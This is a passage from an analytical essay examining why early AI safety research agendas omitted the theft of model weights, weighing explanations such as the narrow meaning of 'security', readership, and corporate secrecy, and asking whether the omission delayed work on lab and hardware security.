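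A proper test would measure the share of AI safety papers that mentioned theft in each year from 2016 to 2022, and compare the years before and after GPT-3. The number of mentions could rise without any increase in attention, because the field was growing. The test would also have to distinguish extracting a model through queries from stealing its weights, since writers called both "model stealing".

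### Other people's work and company secrets

AI researchers may also have assumed that security engineers were already handling the problem. This would have been reasonable, since large companies employ security staff, software theft is an old problem, and a company that has paid for a model doesn't want to lose it. The assumption was common enough that the AI Security Forum, which offers a bootcamp on the subject, lists "Why isn't existing cybersecurity at labs enough?" among its frequently asked questions. The question includes the argument that labs already don't want their weights to leak.

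If the agendas left out theft because it was other people's responsibility, they should refer readers to those people. *Concrete Problems* partly does. Besides its line on security, it describes a separate community that studies the safety and security of systems that interact with the physical world, such as aircraft collision avoidance systems. This acknowledges other specialists in general terms but doesn't cover a company's own servers. None of the agendas states that AI developers were well protected, and Brundage and colleagues wanted cybersecurity to be a major and ongoing priority.

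Later experts didn't think the problem was solved. Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on Anthropic's security team, said in a talk called *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that companies weren't yet on track, though he thought they could be with some work. 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI*, a collection of interview extracts, includes one on what Zvi Mowshowitz considers an absurd lack of security mindset at some AI companies. These judgements show that confidence in the engineers would have been misplaced, but not whether people in 2016 had that confidence.

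The remaining explanation is secrecy. A company that publishes how it protects its models helps thieves, so the employees who knew most about that protection may have been the least free to write about it. *Concrete Problems* had six authors, three at Google Brain and one at OpenAI. If secrecy was the reason, outsiders should have been more willing than employees to raise the subject.

Secrecy could explain why there was so little public detail about defences, but not why the agendas didn't name theft as a problem, since a company can name the problem without revealing its defences. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark worked at universities when they published the 2015 priorities, which left theft out. OpenAI employees were among those who signed the 2018 report, which included it. Ladish was on Anthropic's security team when he and Lennart Heim wrote their 2022 post explaining why they wanted others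 to make information security a priority. Companies may also have done good work that nobody outside has seen, but outsiders could find that out only from the companies' internal records.

The table compares how well each explanation fits four of the documents.

| Explanation | 2015 priorities: no theft | *Concrete Problems*: no theft | 2018 report: some theft | *Unsolved Problems*: one sentence |
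|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow meaning of "security" | Poorly | Well | Well | Partly |
| Declared scope | Poorly | Well | Well | Poorly |
| Readers from machine learning | Poorly | Well | Well | Well |
| Few models worth stealing | Well | Well | Partly | Partly |
| Security engineers had it in hand | Partly | Well | Poorly | Partly |
| Confidential defences | Poorly | Partly | Poorly | Partly |

No explanation fits every document well. Readership and the lack of valuable models make the best pair, because the lack of valuable models explains the 2015 case, which readership explains badly. *Concrete Problems* is the least useful document for choosing between explanations, since nearly all of them fit it. An argument about wording that relies mainly on *Concrete Problems* will look much stronger than it is.

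These ratings are judgements, and four documents are too few to separate six explanations precisely. Several may also have been true together. Someone writing about accidents for machine-learning researchers in 2016, when most models were public, had three good reasons to leave out theft, whatever "security" meant.

### Whether the omission delayed anything

A delay in planning for theft would matter, and *Unsolved Problems* gives a good argument why. It cites a report for the US Department of Defense which found that people make about 75% of the most critical safety decisions early in a system's development. It adds that the internet's designers built it without security in mind, and that decades of patches haven't made up for this. If AI developers built their computer systems without planning for theft, they may also find that later patches don't make up for it.

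Attention seems to have come slowly. Ladish and Heim presented their 2022 post as a follow-up to Zabel and Muehlhauser's, which was almost three years old, and still argued that the subject deserved priority. RAND's detailed guide came out two years later.

Showing that the agendas caused any of this is much harder. If *Concrete Problems* had included a sixth problem about preventing model theft, machine-learning students would probably have worked on detecting model extraction, which researchers took up anyway. They wouldn't have rebuilt Google's access controls, because a company's security depends mostly on its budget and whom it hires. In a discussion under the 2022 post by Ladish and Heim, one participant doubted that an ordinary small or medium-sized technology company could secure the development of very advanced AI, and thought that doing so might take extraordinary effort.

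A harmful delay is most plausible in hardware, since new chips take years to design. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues wrote that secure processors were much more expensive than ordinary ones and that, as far as they knew, nobody had developed any specifically for AI. Six years later, some of the equipment needed for RAND's highest security level still didn't exist.

This example, however, counts against the argument about the agendas. A prominent 2018 report named the problem, listed questions for researchers, and had the support of people at OpenAI and Oxford, but progress was slow. Naming the problem in *Concrete Problems* might not have gotten the hardware built either. Weak demand was probably the bigger obstacle, because few companies will pay extra for chips that protect a model they are about to publish.

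The agendas may have had more effect on careers. Some people choose a field because an agenda makes it look important, and if an earlier agenda had covered theft, a few of them might have become security engineers at AI companies several years sooner. Zabel and Muehlhauser wrote their post to encourage people to choose security careers. No source measures how many people the post persuaded, or how many more an earlier agenda might have persuaded.

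### Cause, cover or reflection

People who blame the word "security" for the omission of theft could mean any of three things. They might mean that the word caused the omission, so that a broader definition would have led researchers to include theft. They might mean that the word made an omission with other causes harder to notice. Or they might mean only that the word reflected what researchers were already working on.

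Most of the evidence suggests that the word did not keep theft out of view. Russell and colleagues discussed security broadly but left out theft, and Rodriguez and his co-authors left out server theft even though it fit closely under one of their headings. Steinhardt signed a report that covered theft and then co-wrote an agenda that barely covered it. All of them had the words or ideas they needed to discuss theft. The word may have had this effect on some readers who knew only *Concrete Problems*, but no document from the period records such a reader.

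The documents that survive from these years offer good evidence that the meaning of "security" followed existing research. Amodei and colleagues cited the published machine-learning research on attackers, which was about crafted inputs and bad data. When security researchers and companies began to publish on stolen models and the protection of weights, "AI security" came to include those subjects too.

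The claim that the word made the absence of theft harder to notice is plausible. Someone who checks whether an agenda deals with attackers will find a heading called "security" or "cybersecurity" and may reasonably stop there. A missing heading would have been easier to notice. The two surveys from 2024 are consistent with this, since both kept a heading from the 2021 agenda but dropped the sentence about private models. So is the question that the AI Security Forum has to answer, because people who ask it already believe that someone is responsible for security. But the surveys may have dropped the sentence merely because it was short, and the people asking the question may never have read an agenda.

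An experiment could help separate these possibilities. Researchers could describe an AI company to machine-learning students and ask them to list the attacks it should prepare for. Beforehand, one group would read the line on security from *Concrete Problems* with summaries of its six references, another would read the 2015 survey's gloss of the same word, "How can I prevent unauthorized access?", and a third would read nothing. If the students who read about manipulation listed theft less often than those who read nothing, the narrow examples would be keeping them from thinking of a threat they could otherwise think of. If those two groups listed theft equally rarely and only the students who read about unauthorised access listed it more often, the first two groups would have missed it because nothing reminded them of it.
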